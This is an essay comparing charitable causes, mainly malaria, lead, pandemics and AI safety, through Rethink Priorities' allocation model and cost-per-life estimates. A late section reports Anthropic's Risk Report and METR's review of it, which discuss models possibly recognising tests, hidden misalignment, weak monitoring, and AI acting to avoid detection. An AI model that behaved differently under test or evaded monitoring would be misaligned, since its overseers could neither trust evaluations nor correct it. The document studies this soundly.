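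2. The researchers put the results in a grid of six time periods and eight risk profiles. The periods run from the next five years to more than 500 years ahead. A risk profile is a rule for reducing a range of possible results to one number. One profile takes the expected value, while others discount optimistic scenarios or give extra weight to harm.
3. Each worldview has a set of moral weights, which convert the different units into human life-years.
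4. It also has a weight between 0 and 1 for each time period, and one of the risk profiles.
5. A worldview that expects AI to disrupt other work takes a percentage off the score of every fund outside AI safety.
6. The model distributes an assumed budget of $200 million in steps of $2 million. After each step it lowers the score of any fund that received money, to reflect diminishing returns.
7. It repeats this with nine methods of combining the worldviews, then averages the nine results, with more weight on the methods that the researchers trust more.

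Rethink Priorities uses 14 worldviews and gives each a credence, a number for its confidence in that worldview. Five of them, which together have 30% of the credence, give no weight to effects more than 100 years away.

The discount for AI was 40%. Davis asked several people who work on cause prioritisation or AI what figure seemed appropriate, and combined their answers with his own judgement. He called the result an approximation that wasn't based on a rigorous model. He said he would like to separate the chance that AI makes a programme useless from the chance that it makes the programme less effective.

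The model has changed since then. According to Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, each fund now has its own multiplier for the effects of AI, which can be above 1 if AI would make the fund's work more effective. The model handles extinction separately. Each worldview has one factor for the chance that long-term effects fade and another for the chance that nobody can tell whether they are good or bad. There are now six methods for combining worldviews, down from nine.

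### An example with two funds and two worldviews

Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* starts with $10 million and one worldview, which counts only humans and follows expected value. The difficulty appears when a second worldview is added. The figures below are invented.

Suppose the first $2 million given to a health fund saves 20,000 life-years soon, at $100 each. The same sum given to an AI fund saves an expected 6,000 life-years within 100 years and 1 million after that. Each further $2 million does 10% less good at the health fund and 20% less at the AI fund.

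Under a cautious worldview with 60% credence, only the first 100 years count, and a sceptical risk profile reduces the AI fund's result to a quarter. Under a long-term worldview with 40% credence, every year counts fully and the expected value needs no reduction. Both worldviews take 40% off the health fund's score to allow for disruption by AI. The first $2 million then has these scores, in life-years:

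| Worldview | Health fund | AI fund |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious (60%) | 12,000 | 1,500 |
| Long-term (40%) | 12,000 | 1,006,000 |

One way to combine the worldviews is to average their scores, weighted by credence. The health fund then scores 12,000 and the AI fund about 403,000. After four steps, the AI fund's score has fallen to about 165,000, but this is still far above the health fund's, so the AI fund receives all $10 million. The cautious worldview has no effect on the outcome, even though it has 60% of the credence.

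Another method is Nash bargaining, which treats the worldviews like parties negotiating a deal. It adds up the good that a split does under each worldview, raises each total to the power of that worldview's credence, and chooses the split that makes the product of the results highest. Here that gives $6 million to health and $4 million to AI. Multiplying every score in the long-term row by 1,000 would not change the split, because it would multiply the product for every possible split by the same factor. Bargaining can therefore combine worldviews that have no common scale, which is the problem that troubles Coefficient Giving.

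But bargaining makes the credences much more important. If the cautious worldview had 40% and the long-term one 60%, the split would reverse, with $4 million for health and $6 million for AI. Rethink Priorities has to choose its credences by judgement, much as Coefficient Giving chooses its shares. It also has to decide how far to trust each method. If it trusted averaging and bargaining equally, health would get $3 million and AI $7 million in the original example.

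The weight on the far future can matter even more. If the long-term worldview counted distant life-years at 1% of their value, the AI fund's score in that row would fall to 16,000, and averaging would give all $10 million to health instead of AI. In the real model, the distant benefits are so large that almost any weight on them gives the catastrophe funds very high scores. Rethink Priorities relies on risk aversion and the worldviews that ignore the far future to keep those scores from determining the whole allocation.

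### How the AI fund gets its score

No trial shows how many life-years an AI safety grant saves, so the researchers calculate the figure from assumptions about extinction. They need to estimate how large the total risk is, what share of it comes from AI rather than pandemics or nuclear war, and how far the fund's grants could reduce it. Rethink Priorities warns that small changes in these shares can move significant parts of the allocation. For this reason, it says in *Cross-Cause Fund* that it is less confident in the split among the catastrophe funds than in the other splits.

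To value a reduction in risk, the model largely follows a theory known as the "time of perils". It holds that humanity is living through an unusually dangerous period, and that the risk of extinction will fall if people survive it. The value of the future is then a sum over all later years:

expected value = sum of (chance of surviving to a year × value of that year)

A grant that makes extinction less likely now raises every term in this sum, and the total increase is the grant's expected benefit.

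The size of that benefit depends on how safe the world becomes afterwards. If the later risk is 1% a century, humanity survives for about 100 more centuries on average. At 0.1% a century it survives for about 1,000, and the same grant is worth roughly ten times as much. The benefit is far smaller if the risk never falls.

Laura Duffy, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, explained that the team chose this theory partly because it keeps the calculations manageable and partly because people who work on these risks would consider it fair. She accepted that the future might not follow such a path at all, and wanted later versions to include others. Starting from a field's own assumptions is reasonable, but it means that the AI fund's score includes an optimistic assumption that many of the fund's supporters share, whereas GiveWell applies sceptical discounts to its own results. Rethink Priorities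 says it adjusts estimates so that cautious, self-critical funds are not put at a disadvantage, and that these adjustments also require subjective judgement.

The model also represents political work poorly. It assumes that every fund's returns fall as the fund receives more money, so it cannot represent a campaign that achieves nothing until it has enough support. It does not distinguish between a grant that becomes less likely to succeed and one that becomes more likely to do harm. Rethink Priorities also notes that one badly judged action can damage the prospects of related policy work. The model leaves this out, and Rethink Priorities thinks the omission may matter most for AI, where several groups try to influence the same governments.

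### Where the money goes

The May 2026 split gave the largest share, 46% or $92 million of the assumed budget, to animal welfare, including 13% to the EA Animal Welfare Fund. The two health funds and the three catastrophe funds shared the other 54%.

Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* gives several reasons for the large share for animals. Most of the individuals who can plausibly suffer are animals, and some programmes help a great many of them cheaply. The results are also easier to observe than those of work on catastrophes. The share is not larger because animals may matter very little and animal funds can use only a limited amount of money well.

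When a commenter on Rethink Priorities' announcement doubted that current animal charities would still matter in a world transformed by AI, Davis replied that raising the discount from 40% to 90% would not give the AI fund much more money. It would reduce the total for catastrophes, because the discount also applied to work on pandemics and nuclear weapons. In the invented example, a 90% discount would leave the health fund's first three steps with scores of 2,000, 1,800 and 1,620 under the cautious worldview, still ahead of the AI fund's 1,500, because that worldview would still give little weight to long shots.

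Webster reports in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the first distribution was more than $700,000 and followed the split recommended at the time. That amount is less than half of one $2 million step. The diminishing returns that justify spreading $200 million hardly apply to so little money. A donor who accepted a single worldview and method would give the whole sum to whichever fund scored highest at the first step.

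Rethink Priorities replies that each gift is part of a much larger "megadonor" budget, so the split should suit that combined budget. This reasoning works if the fund eventually grows to roughly that size, or if other donors follow the same advice. Otherwise, a small donor who wants to bring total spending closer to the ideal split should give to whichever fund is furthest below its share. Uncertainty about values may still be a reason to divide a small gift, but Coefficient Giving does not think a small donor needs to.

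### Researchers' leanings and published assumptions

A model with so many judgements can reflect the preferences of the people who build it. Nick Laing, a commenter on the announcement, asked Anthropic's model Claude to assess the earlier work of the research team listed on Rethink Priorities' website. Claude found a strong emphasis on animal welfare and catastrophic risks. Laing said half the team had previously advocated work on animal welfare and none seemed to have a special interest in global health. Laing admired the work but thought a project with perhaps hundreds of subjective decisions needed a team with more varied views.

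Davis answered that the people on Laing's list were not the project's main contributors, and that its leader, Carmen van Schoubroeck, had begun her career in effective altruism as a global health researcher. He said supporters of each cause had told him that Rethink Priorities favoured the others. He did not claim his team was unbiased, and thought no organisation in effective altruism was. His main defence was that Rethink Priorities publishes its assumptions, so critics can point to a particular number and explain why it is wrong.

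Rethink Priorities has also received grants from, or done paid research for, the organisations behind seven of the eight funds it evaluates. It discloses these links and says that nobody outside Rethink Priorities helped choose the funds. Because the links cover all three cause areas, they give little reason to suspect that it favours one cause, though they could make it reluctant to exclude a fund.

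Publishing the assumptions has already exposed one mistake. After the first distribution, a reader, Vasco Grilo, asked Rethink Priorities how it had estimated that cage-free campaigns help 3.6 to 22 hens per dollar. Duffy explained that she had combined Animal Charity Evaluators' estimate of 2 to 44 hens with The Humane League's figure of 2. She had multiplied the lower figure by 6 to 15, because campaigns bring changes forward, and then cut it by 70%, because extra money probably does less good than past spending. While checking, she found that the upper limit should have been 29, and corrected it.

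The exchange supports Davis's defence, but the mistake was only a typing error in a description. The multiplier and the 70% cut are guesses. Grilo could question them, and asked whether the other estimate needed a similar cut, but nobody has a measurement to check them against. The same is true of the 40% discount for AI and the credence in each worldview. GiveWell could revise its estimate for cash transfers when a new study appeared in Kenya, but no comparable evidence will show how much confidence a donor should have in a worldview that ignores the far future.

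Laing made a related point by comparing the economists Stiglitz and Friedman, who both did excellent work but often reached nearly opposite conclusions. Economists can read both, but only Rethink Priorities has built a model of this kind for donors. Davis agreed that rival groups would make bias easier to detect.

Donors can test some of the assumptions with the Donor Compass, a free online quiz that runs a version of the model with the user's own answers. An advanced mode shows all the inputs, but these can be hard to understand. A commenter on *Announcing the Rethink Priorities Cross-Cause Fund* could not tell what a setting of 20% or 50% meant on the slider for AI risk, and the slider also confused a colleague. Rethink Priorities' *Data Viewer (user guide) for Donor Compass and Cross-Cause Fund* describes another tool that displays the estimates for each fund, and warns users that there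 is a lot of data.

A sensitivity analysis would help more, because it would show which guesses change the split and which hardly matter. Rethink Priorities is preparing a detailed one. It already believes that views about animals, risk and the far future affect the allocation at least as much as cost-effectiveness does. If so, another trial of a malaria drug would probably change the split less than a modest shift in the credences given to those views.

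## How climate change, lead pollution, pandemics and AI score beside malaria

Any method a donor uses to divide money between causes requires estimates of how much harm each problem does, how much others already spend on it and how much difference more money would make. For malaria, analysts know all three fairly well. The World Health Organization estimates that the disease killed 597,000 people in 2023 and that governments and donors spent about $4 billion fighting it that year. Randomised trials have measured how well drugs and bed nets work. Climate change, lead pollution, pandemics and AI are harder to score, for different reasons.

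The table's figures for climate change and pandemics come from Todd's 2026 article. The figure for AI spending is the total from the donors listed in *AI safety funder bulletin*, a directory of grantmakers. The extinction estimate comes from a forecasting tournament that Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) cite in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. For lead, the lower death toll comes from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre that estimates causes of death worldwide, and the higher one comes from World Bank economists.

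| Problem | Scale: harm | Neglectedness: yearly spending | Tractability: evidence that money helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 597,000 deaths (World Health Organization, 2023) | $4 billion from all sources (World Health Organization, 2023) | Randomised trials of drugs and nets |
| Climate change | Probably 2–3°C of warming; at worst, 30% off world output (Todd, 2026) | $1.6 trillion in total, including $6–10 billion from philanthropists (Todd, 2026) | Falling emissions in most rich countries; cheaper solar panels and batteries |
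| Lead pollution | 1.5 million deaths (IHME, 2021) or 5.5 million (World Bank, 2019) | About $15 million from philanthropists (Open Philanthropy, 2024) | Blood tests and product surveys before and after a crackdown |
| Pandemics | Over 20 million deaths from COVID-19; an engineered disease could kill far more (Todd, 2026) | $1 billion from philanthropists; probably under $10 billion in total on the worst cases (Todd, 2026) | Tests of single measures, such as vaccines; none of a whole defence |
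| AI | Roughly a 3% chance of human extinction this century (Saeri and colleagues, 2026) | About $1.8 billion from philanthropists, expected for 2026 (*AI safety funder bulletin*) | Expert judgement and indirect signs, such as researchers trained |

The spending figures for malaria and climate change include government money, while those for lead and AI cover only philanthropic spending. Dividing one row by another without adjusting for this difference can therefore mislead.

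### Climate change and neglected solutions

Climate change is a diffuse, slow problem, but most governments have signed binding treaties to address it, and the world spends about 400 times as much on it as on malaria. If the two problems were equally tractable and returns were logarithmic, climate change would have to be about 400 times as large as malaria for the next dollar to do as much good.

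Todd gives figures on food and income to explain why 80,000 Hours doubts that climate change will end civilisation. With 5°C of warming, maize yields near the equator would fall by about 24%, while wheat yields in temperate regions would probably rise by about 18%. Innovation has raised crop yields by around 200% since 1961, despite warming. In the most pessimistic economic studies, climate change reduces world output by 30%. If growth continues at 2.5% a year, people in 75 years will be about six times as rich as today without that loss and 4.2 times as rich with it. The poorest people will suffer most, which these averages don't show. The distinction between a terrible problem and an existential one matters much less to a donor who gives little weight to the far future.

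The climate score depends heavily on whose money the analyst counts. Much of the $1.6 trillion is commercial investment in things like solar farms. Counting only the $6–10 billion from philanthropists makes climate change look 160 to 270 times more neglected, a difference of between four and five points on 80,000 Hours' scale, which is enough to change a ranking. The wider count is right for a donor who wants to pay for solar panels, which investors already fund, but misleading for one who wants to fund something investors ignore.

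*There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems*, an essay from the effective altruism community, proposes measuring how many people or dollars go to a particular solution instead of to the whole problem. Funders spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on preventing nuclear war, for example, but only a small fraction of that on ways to grow food without sunlight if a war darkened the sky. A reader added malaria nets as another example. Helping poor countries is hardly a neglected cause, given how much foreign aid there is, but nets were still short of money.

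The essay's climate example shows how the argument can go wrong, because an outsider can easily assume that few people work in an unfamiliar field. The essay says that only a few organisations protect rainforests, but another reader replied that natural solutions of this kind receive more money than almost anything else in climate philanthropy.

A solution may also be neglected for a good reason. A biotechnology worker compared such a solution to a start-up that makes a rare kind of sensor. The company has almost no competitors if an analyst counts only makers of that sensor, but many if the analyst counts everyone who sells tests for the same purpose. Narrow enough definitions can make anything look neglected. For example, each poor person whom no charity has reached could count as a separate problem with no funding, even if helping that person costs as much as helping anyone else.

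*tlevin's quick takes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls neglectedness a heuristic for tractability. Past spending suggests that others have taken the best opportunities, but they may have spent the money badly, so tlevin would rather judge directly what more money can do now. This seems right once a donor has a specific project to assess. Neglectedness is still useful for choosing which fields to search, and for people choosing a career. A career in a field can last 10 or 20 years, and the best solution may change several times in that period, whereas a donor can switch solutions next year.

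### Lead pollution and a quick test for slow harm

Lead lowers children's intelligence and raises adults' risk of heart disease. Doctors cannot tell whether lead caused a particular patient's heart attack, so researchers estimate the total from statistical links between exposure and disease. Larsen and Sánchez-Triana's World Bank estimate of 5.5 million deaths is more than three times IHME's, mainly because it includes heart damage that does not come from higher blood pressure. The scale of harm from lead is therefore much more uncertain than that from malaria.

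But a blood test can show within months whether someone's lead exposure has fallen, long before any effect on heart disease appears. In 2020 UNICEF and the charity Pure Earth used such tests to estimate that about one in three children worldwide, up to 800 million, had at least 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, a level at which health agencies recommend action.

Testing also helped researchers find sources of lead and check whether a remedy worked. In Bangladesh, a team from Stanford University and a Dhaka research institute traced lead in pregnant women's blood to turmeric that processors had brightened with a lead-based pigment. The government fined sellers and warned the public in 2019. The share of turmeric samples containing the pigment fell from 47% that year to zero in 2021, and blood lead levels fell among mill workers. The study had no comparison group, but it is hard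 to think of another explanation for such a large and sudden fall.

Lead pollution attracted large donors only after this kind of evidence had accumulated. The Lead Exposure Elimination Project, a charity founded in 2020, began by testing paint on sale in Malawi and using the results to persuade the government to enforce a limit. In September 2024 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) launched the Lead Exposure Action Fund with more than $100 million from several donors. Open Philanthropy estimated at the time that philanthropists were spending only about $15 million a year on lead exposure. If the fund spends $100 million over four years, it will raise that to about $40 million a year. If returns are logarithmic, an extra dollar would then do a little over a third as much good as before.

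Nobody had run a trial showing that cleaner turmeric prevents heart attacks 40 years later, so funders relied on a measure that changes quickly and on separate evidence that it predicts harm. A long lag is therefore a much smaller obstacle when such a measure exists.

### What COVID-19 confirmed about pandemics

80,000 Hours began warning about pandemics in 2014 without any trial to cite. It argued that major pandemics arise every few decades and that the world was doing little to prepare for the next one. COVID-19 arrived six years later and caused over $10 trillion of economic damage, according to Todd.

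COVID-19 confirmed that the threat was real and that most countries were poorly prepared, but it is weaker evidence of how often such pandemics happen. The chance of at least one in the six years after the warning was about 18% if they strike every 30 years on average, and about 6% if they strike every century. COVID-19 should therefore triple the odds a person gives to the higher rate over the lower one, but someone who began with strong reasons to believe the lower rate could still reasonably believe it.

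Pandemics like COVID-19 alone would not put pandemic risk far above malaria either. If such a pandemic killed 20 million people every 30 years, the average would be about 670,000 deaths a year, close to malaria's toll. If it happened every 100 years, the average would be 200,000. Most of the people COVID-19 killed were old, so each death also took away fewer years of life than a young child's death from malaria. The high ranking depends on engineered diseases, which Todd thinks could kill over 90% of humanity. COVID-19 killed about 1% of the people it infected, so it is weak evidence about such diseases.

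It is also weak evidence that early grants would have helped. Todd describes several ways to stop the next outbreak. Laboratories could regularly sequence genetic material in waste water and look for anything growing exponentially, which might reveal even an unknown virus. Governments could stockpile protective equipment for essential workers, and building owners could install ultraviolet lights that sterilise the air. Together these measures might cut transmission until each infected person passed the disease to fewer than one other on average, so that the outbreak died out.

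Researchers can test a lamp or a mask in a laboratory and a vaccine in a trial, but only an outbreak can test whether the whole system works, including whether officials act on warnings. Todd thinks it is unclear whether the world is any better prepared now than before COVID-19. If that is right, even a disaster on that scale does not guarantee lasting spending on preparedness, which may remain neglected for a long time.

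### How fast AI safety funding has grown

AI safety has become much less neglected in two years. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The funder is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August. Its biosecurity grants have also grown, from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million so far in 2026.

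Coefficient Giving recently approved its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation that will research alignment, or how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The funder has also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to control AI systems that might be untrustworthy.

The best available total for AI safety funding comes from *AI safety funder bulletin*, whose entries add up to about $550 million in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026. These totals count some money twice because a few of the listed funders give to one another. The bulletin also lists $400 million for Coefficient Giving in 2025, compared with the funder's own figure of $351 million, probably because the bulletin includes some grants outside the three areas that the funder's figure covers.

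One of the larger entries in the expected total for 2026, $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, is a guess. The foundation is a nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI. According to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026), it plans to spend at least $1 billion this year, but this covers medical research, jobs and community programmes as well as what it calls AI resilience. The AI resilience category also includes preparing for natural epidemics.

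The totals leave out governments and companies. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history based on a database of 323 events, credits the British government's AI Security Institute with $159 million. It also says that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, but this is doubtful because the database counts only grants that could be listed individually. The database records $335 million from all sources between 2024 and mid-2026, less than Coefficient Giving says it committed in 2025 alone.

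AI companies' own spending on safety could matter more. If it were a steady $1 billion a year, including it would raise the field's 2026 total from $1.8 billion to $2.8 billion, so AI risk would look less neglected. But the total would have grown by about 80% since 2025 instead of more than tripling, so the value of an extra dollar would have fallen less over the year.

Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that a further $40 billion a year in giving depends on two stock market listings. If they go ahead and even a tenth of that money reaches AI safety, the field's philanthropic funding would triple again.

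### What a sixfold rise does to the next dollar

Coefficient Giving's commitments will have grown about sixfold between 2024 and 2026, and the field as a whole may have grown about as much. Longview Philanthropy, the second-largest funder in *AI safety funder bulletin*, directed roughly $30 million in 2024. The directory's estimate for 2026 is $350 million, assuming the second half of the year matches the first.

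The formula for marginal value divides by current spending, so a sixfold rise in spending, with nothing else changed, means the next dollar does one-sixth as much good. A donor who thought AI work was 100 times as valuable as global health at 2024 funding levels should now put the figure at about 17, assuming global health funding stayed the same. That is still a large advantage, but well short of the hundredfold gap that 80,000 Hours wants before it is reasonably confident in a ranking.

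The money already added does more good per dollar than that, because the earlier dollars in the increase do more good than the later ones. On average, each added dollar does about 36% as much good as a dollar did before the increase. A sixfold increase is about 2.6 doublings, so if each doubling solves 1% of the problem, the whole increase solves about 2.6%.

The fall would be smaller if returns diminished more slowly. Under the flatter curve that Open Philanthropy used for GiveWell's programmes in 2021, a sixfold rise in spending only halves the value of the next dollar. But research may not expand as easily as malaria drug delivery.

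Scale or tractability could also have risen since 2024. If the chance that present work will affect the outcome had doubled, and each doubling of resources now solved three times as much of the problem, the two changes together would cancel a sixfold rise in spending.

Coefficient Giving thinks that AI able to transform society may arrive within a few years, so more of the danger may fall within the period that today's grants can influence. It also notes that capable models allow research that was previously impossible. For example, an experiment on whether a language model deceives its trainers could not have been run in 2010, because no suitable model existed. In the *Genealogy* database, work on foundations and strategy fell from 67% of events from 2005 to 2013 to 6% from 2024 to mid-2026, while technical safety rose to about 60%.

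Faster AI progress could also make the problem less tractable. A research programme that needs ten years is worth little if dangerous systems arrive in three. Short timelines therefore favour some AI safety projects and count against others, and they do not always raise the value of giving the field another dollar.

Coefficient Giving also expects today's grants to make later ones more useful. As in global health, it wants organisations to grow before any large increase in funding arrives. Early spending of this kind can have increasing returns, much as early work on a political campaign can make later donations more likely to secure a win. The plan makes sense if the money comes and the organisations use it well.

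AI safety may now be shorter of people than of money. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) counted about 400 full-time staff in the field in 2022, 300 of them technical researchers, and Todd puts the number of researchers working on control and alignment today at around 1,000. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and it encourages its grantees to budget for higher salaries, so some of the extra money will go to paying the same people more. An additional dollar may therefore be worth much less than it used to be, and an additional skilled researcher worth more, so a donor and someone choosing a career could reasonably reach different conclusions.

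None of this establishes that the next dollar will do as much good as it would have in 2024, and Coefficient Giving's announcement does not estimate how much good the last grants of 2026 will do compared with those of 2024. The funder says it is finding many projects it is excited about and approving them faster. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Good opportunities may have become more common or easier to recognise, or the funder may be checking them less thoroughly.

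*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) gives a mathematical argument that the returns to safety work do not diminish steeply as reliability improves. It measures reliability in "nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, and one that works 99.99% of the time has four. If an existential catastrophe has a constant chance of happening each year, adding a nine divides that chance by ten, which makes civilisation last ten times as long on average.

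The conclusion depends on what a donor counts. Cutting the risk from 10% to 1% removes nine percentage points, while cutting it from 1% to 0.1% removes 0.9. A donor who counts only the people now at risk will therefore see the second cut as about a tenth as valuable as the first, but one who values a longer future in proportion to its length can see it as the greater gain. The argument also leaves out cost. If each further tenfold cut costs ten times as much as the last, returns could still fall sharply for anyone who does not give great weight to the far future.

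### Scoring tractability without outcome data

The money and people devoted to a problem are fairly easy to count. For AI, analysts have no similar record of what share of the problem doubling those resources would solve, so they have to estimate it.

One approach is to assume that AI is about as tractable as other problems. If most problems lie within a hundredfold range of tractability, doubling the resources devoted to almost any problem that people know how to attack would solve between 1% and 100% of it. An analyst with no evidence about AI could then guess 10% and be wrong by at most a factor of ten.

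*ITN 201*, a 2025 essay on the pitfalls of such rough estimates, argues that this reasoning fails for broad and speculative problems. One example is how humanity should divide up the resources of space. This problem may be enormous and solvable in theory, but people today may be able to influence only a small part of it. The essay suggests defining the problem as only the part that current work can affect, and reducing the estimate of its scale to match.

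The correction can be large. If present research can address only 5% of the danger from AI, and doubling resources would solve 10% of that part, the doubling would solve 0.5% of the whole, which is below the supposed range. The opposite mistake is to use a broad definition of the problem for scale and a narrow one for spending. Counting every possible AI catastrophe as harm but only philanthropic grants as resources makes the next dollar look more effective than it is.

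Another approach is to ask experts. In late 2025 Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 of them using the Delphi method, in which people give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Over three rounds the experts rated 24 AI risks. They also judged who was most vulnerable to each and who was most responsible for dealing with it.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if organisations and governments continued their existing practices. The highest published figure for an individual risk was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so the category includes events far smaller than COVID-19. Saeri and colleagues caution that the percentages summarise beliefs, and that slightly different definitions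 could move some risks above or below 10%.

The study did not ask how tractable each risk was, but one of its comparisons bears on this. When the experts imagined that people had adopted pragmatic safety measures, they gave only five risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe. Their estimate for competition between AI developers fell from 16.6% to 10% or less. The experts evidently think that people could reduce many of these dangers, which is some reason to believe it. But the comparison leaves out the cost of the measures, some of which might need agreement between rival governments, so it does not show how much doubling donors' money would reduce the risks.

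Funders can also use proxies, things they can observe now and expect to affect the outcome later. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that it is simplistic to expect every piece of safety work to prevent a particular failure. Accidents in complex systems usually have several causes, and diffuse factors such as an organisation's attitude to safety or the resources of its safety team may matter more than any single fault. A funder could reasonably pay to improve those factors, then check whether they had improved.

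Blood lead is only an indirect sign of future heart disease, but it is a trustworthy proxy because researchers have compared it with illness and death in many thousands of people. Nobody can compare the size of an AI company's safety team with the number of AI catastrophes in the same way. Evidence from other dangerous industries suggests that such factors matter, but not how much they matter when an AI system may act to avoid detection.

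More direct evidence would come from examining the models themselves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is one of the most detailed attempts by a company to show that its models are safe. Its section on misalignment rests on eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe misalignment unknown to the company is very unlikely. Other claims concern whether safeguards would limit the harm if a model were misaligned. Anthropic lists as a limitation the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes, in which case good behaviour during testing would be weaker evidence.

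METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed part of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

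The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

The reviewers thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because alignment training or safeguards had worked. This is the most important detail for a donor, because it means the finding provides almost no evidence of how much danger safety spending has removed and will become less reassuring as the models improve.

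## Whether AI work saves more people alive today than malaria programmes

Much of the case for putting AI first depends on people not yet born. Some donors give those people no weight, or think that creating a happy life matters much less than saving one, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. But extinction would also kill everyone alive, about 8.2 billion people, so even a tiny cut in its probability saves many lives in expectation. For these donors, the comparison with malaria programmes depends on how much such a cut costs.

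### The break-even point

At $4,000 per life, GiveWell's average for malaria drugs, $1 billion saves 250,000 people, or about 0.003% of the 8.2 billion alive today. AI work therefore matches malaria programmes if $1 billion lowers the chance of extinction by 0.003 percentage points, for example from 3% to 2.997%.

Some researchers use a smaller unit, the microdoom, which is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. If such a catastrophe would kill everyone, averting one microdoom saves 8,200 lives in expectation. Saving that many people from malaria would cost about $33 million, so AI work saves more lives per dollar if it averts a microdoom for less than that.

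In August 2026 Coefficient Giving (2026) announced that it and GiveWell were giving $276 million to the Against Malaria Foundation for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. *GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history* (Lewars, 2026) reports that the grant pays for 92 million nets and should avert 67,000 deaths. That is about $4,100 per death averted. To save as many people, the same money spent on AI work would have to avert just over eight microdooms.

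The $33 million limit depends on its assumptions. A grant at GiveWell's current funding bar averts a child's death for about $8,000, so AI work could cost up to $66 million per microdoom and still save as many lives per dollar in expectation. But an AI system might take control permanently and leave people alive. If only half of existential catastrophes killed everyone, the limit would fall from $33 million to about $16 million. AI work may also prevent smaller disasters. A one-in-100,000 reduction in the chance of a disaster that kills a billion people would save 10,000 lives in expectation, more than averting a microdoom would.

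Governments can justify paying far more than the malaria donor's limit. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that preventing catastrophes passes ordinary cost-benefit tests without appealing to future generations. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, as the economist Charles Jones calculates in *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk*. A government that counted only 340 million Americans could pay $3.4 billion per microdoom, about 100 times that limit. But a commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* points out that GiveWell's charities save lives for about one two-thousandth of the $10 million. AI work can therefore be an excellent use of American taxes and still do less good per dollar than malaria nets.

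### Counting years instead of lives

Malaria programmes mostly save young children, while extinction would kill people of every age. Suppose a saved child lives another 60 years. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) puts the average remaining life expectancy of people alive today at about 40 years. On these figures, spending $1 billion on malaria programmes saves 15 million life-years, at $67 each, while extinction would destroy 328 billion. Counting life-years instead of lives therefore raises the break-even reduction in extinction risk by half, to about 0.0046 percentage points per $1 billion, and lowers the most a donor should pay per microdoom to $22 million.

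AI work compares even less well with malaria programmes if the catastrophe is some way off, because people alive today will have fewer years left to lose by then. If they had 30 years left on average, the limit would be about $16 million.

In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, Lewis (2018) made an early estimate of the cost per life-year saved by reducing existential risks in general. Lewis assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century and a project that costs $1 billion a year and removes a hundredth of that risk. The average cost was $9,200 per life-year, within a range of $1,500 to $26,000. Lewis concluded that the best global health programmes were more cost-effective, but that reducing existential risk compared well with extra health spending in rich countries.

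The figure of $9,200 per life-year makes the gap look too large, because it averages the cost per life-year across cases, and those in which the work achieves little raise the average a great deal. A donor who wants the most life-years should instead divide the total cost by the expected benefit. Lewis puts the expected benefit of $1 billion at about 330,000 life-years, or about $3,000 per life-year, which is still 45 times the cost of a life-year from malaria programmes.

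A commenter on Lewis's post estimated that AI work could save lives for $125 each, assuming a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within 50 years and that $1 billion would remove a hundredth of that risk. Lewis's central assumptions imply a cost of more than $130,000 per life. The thousandfold gap arises because the commenter assumed ten times the risk and a single payment of $1 billion, rather than $1 billion every year for a century. Lewis's figure for how much the spending reduces the risk comes from a paper on biological risks, while the commenter's is simply an assumption.

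### Three estimates for AI work

The post *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* estimates what one more person in the field achieves. It assumes that the existential risk from AI is above 20% and that about 350 people work on reducing it, and it tries three models:

- If expanding the field to 10,000 people would lower the risk by 10 percentage points in a straight line, each new person averts 10 microdooms.
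- If an ideal workforce would lower it by 20 points, with logarithmic returns, the next person averts 49.
- If the present 350 people already lower it by 10 points, and a tenth of them do 90% of the good, the average person averts 286 and the median person 31.

The post concludes that an extra career averts at least one microdoom, which is equivalent to donating $40 million at $5,000 per life saved. But all three models use as an input the assumption that the field can lower the risk by 10 or 20 percentage points, and no data support that. If expanding the field to 10,000 people lowered the risk by only 0.1 percentage points, the first model would give 0.1 microdooms per person.

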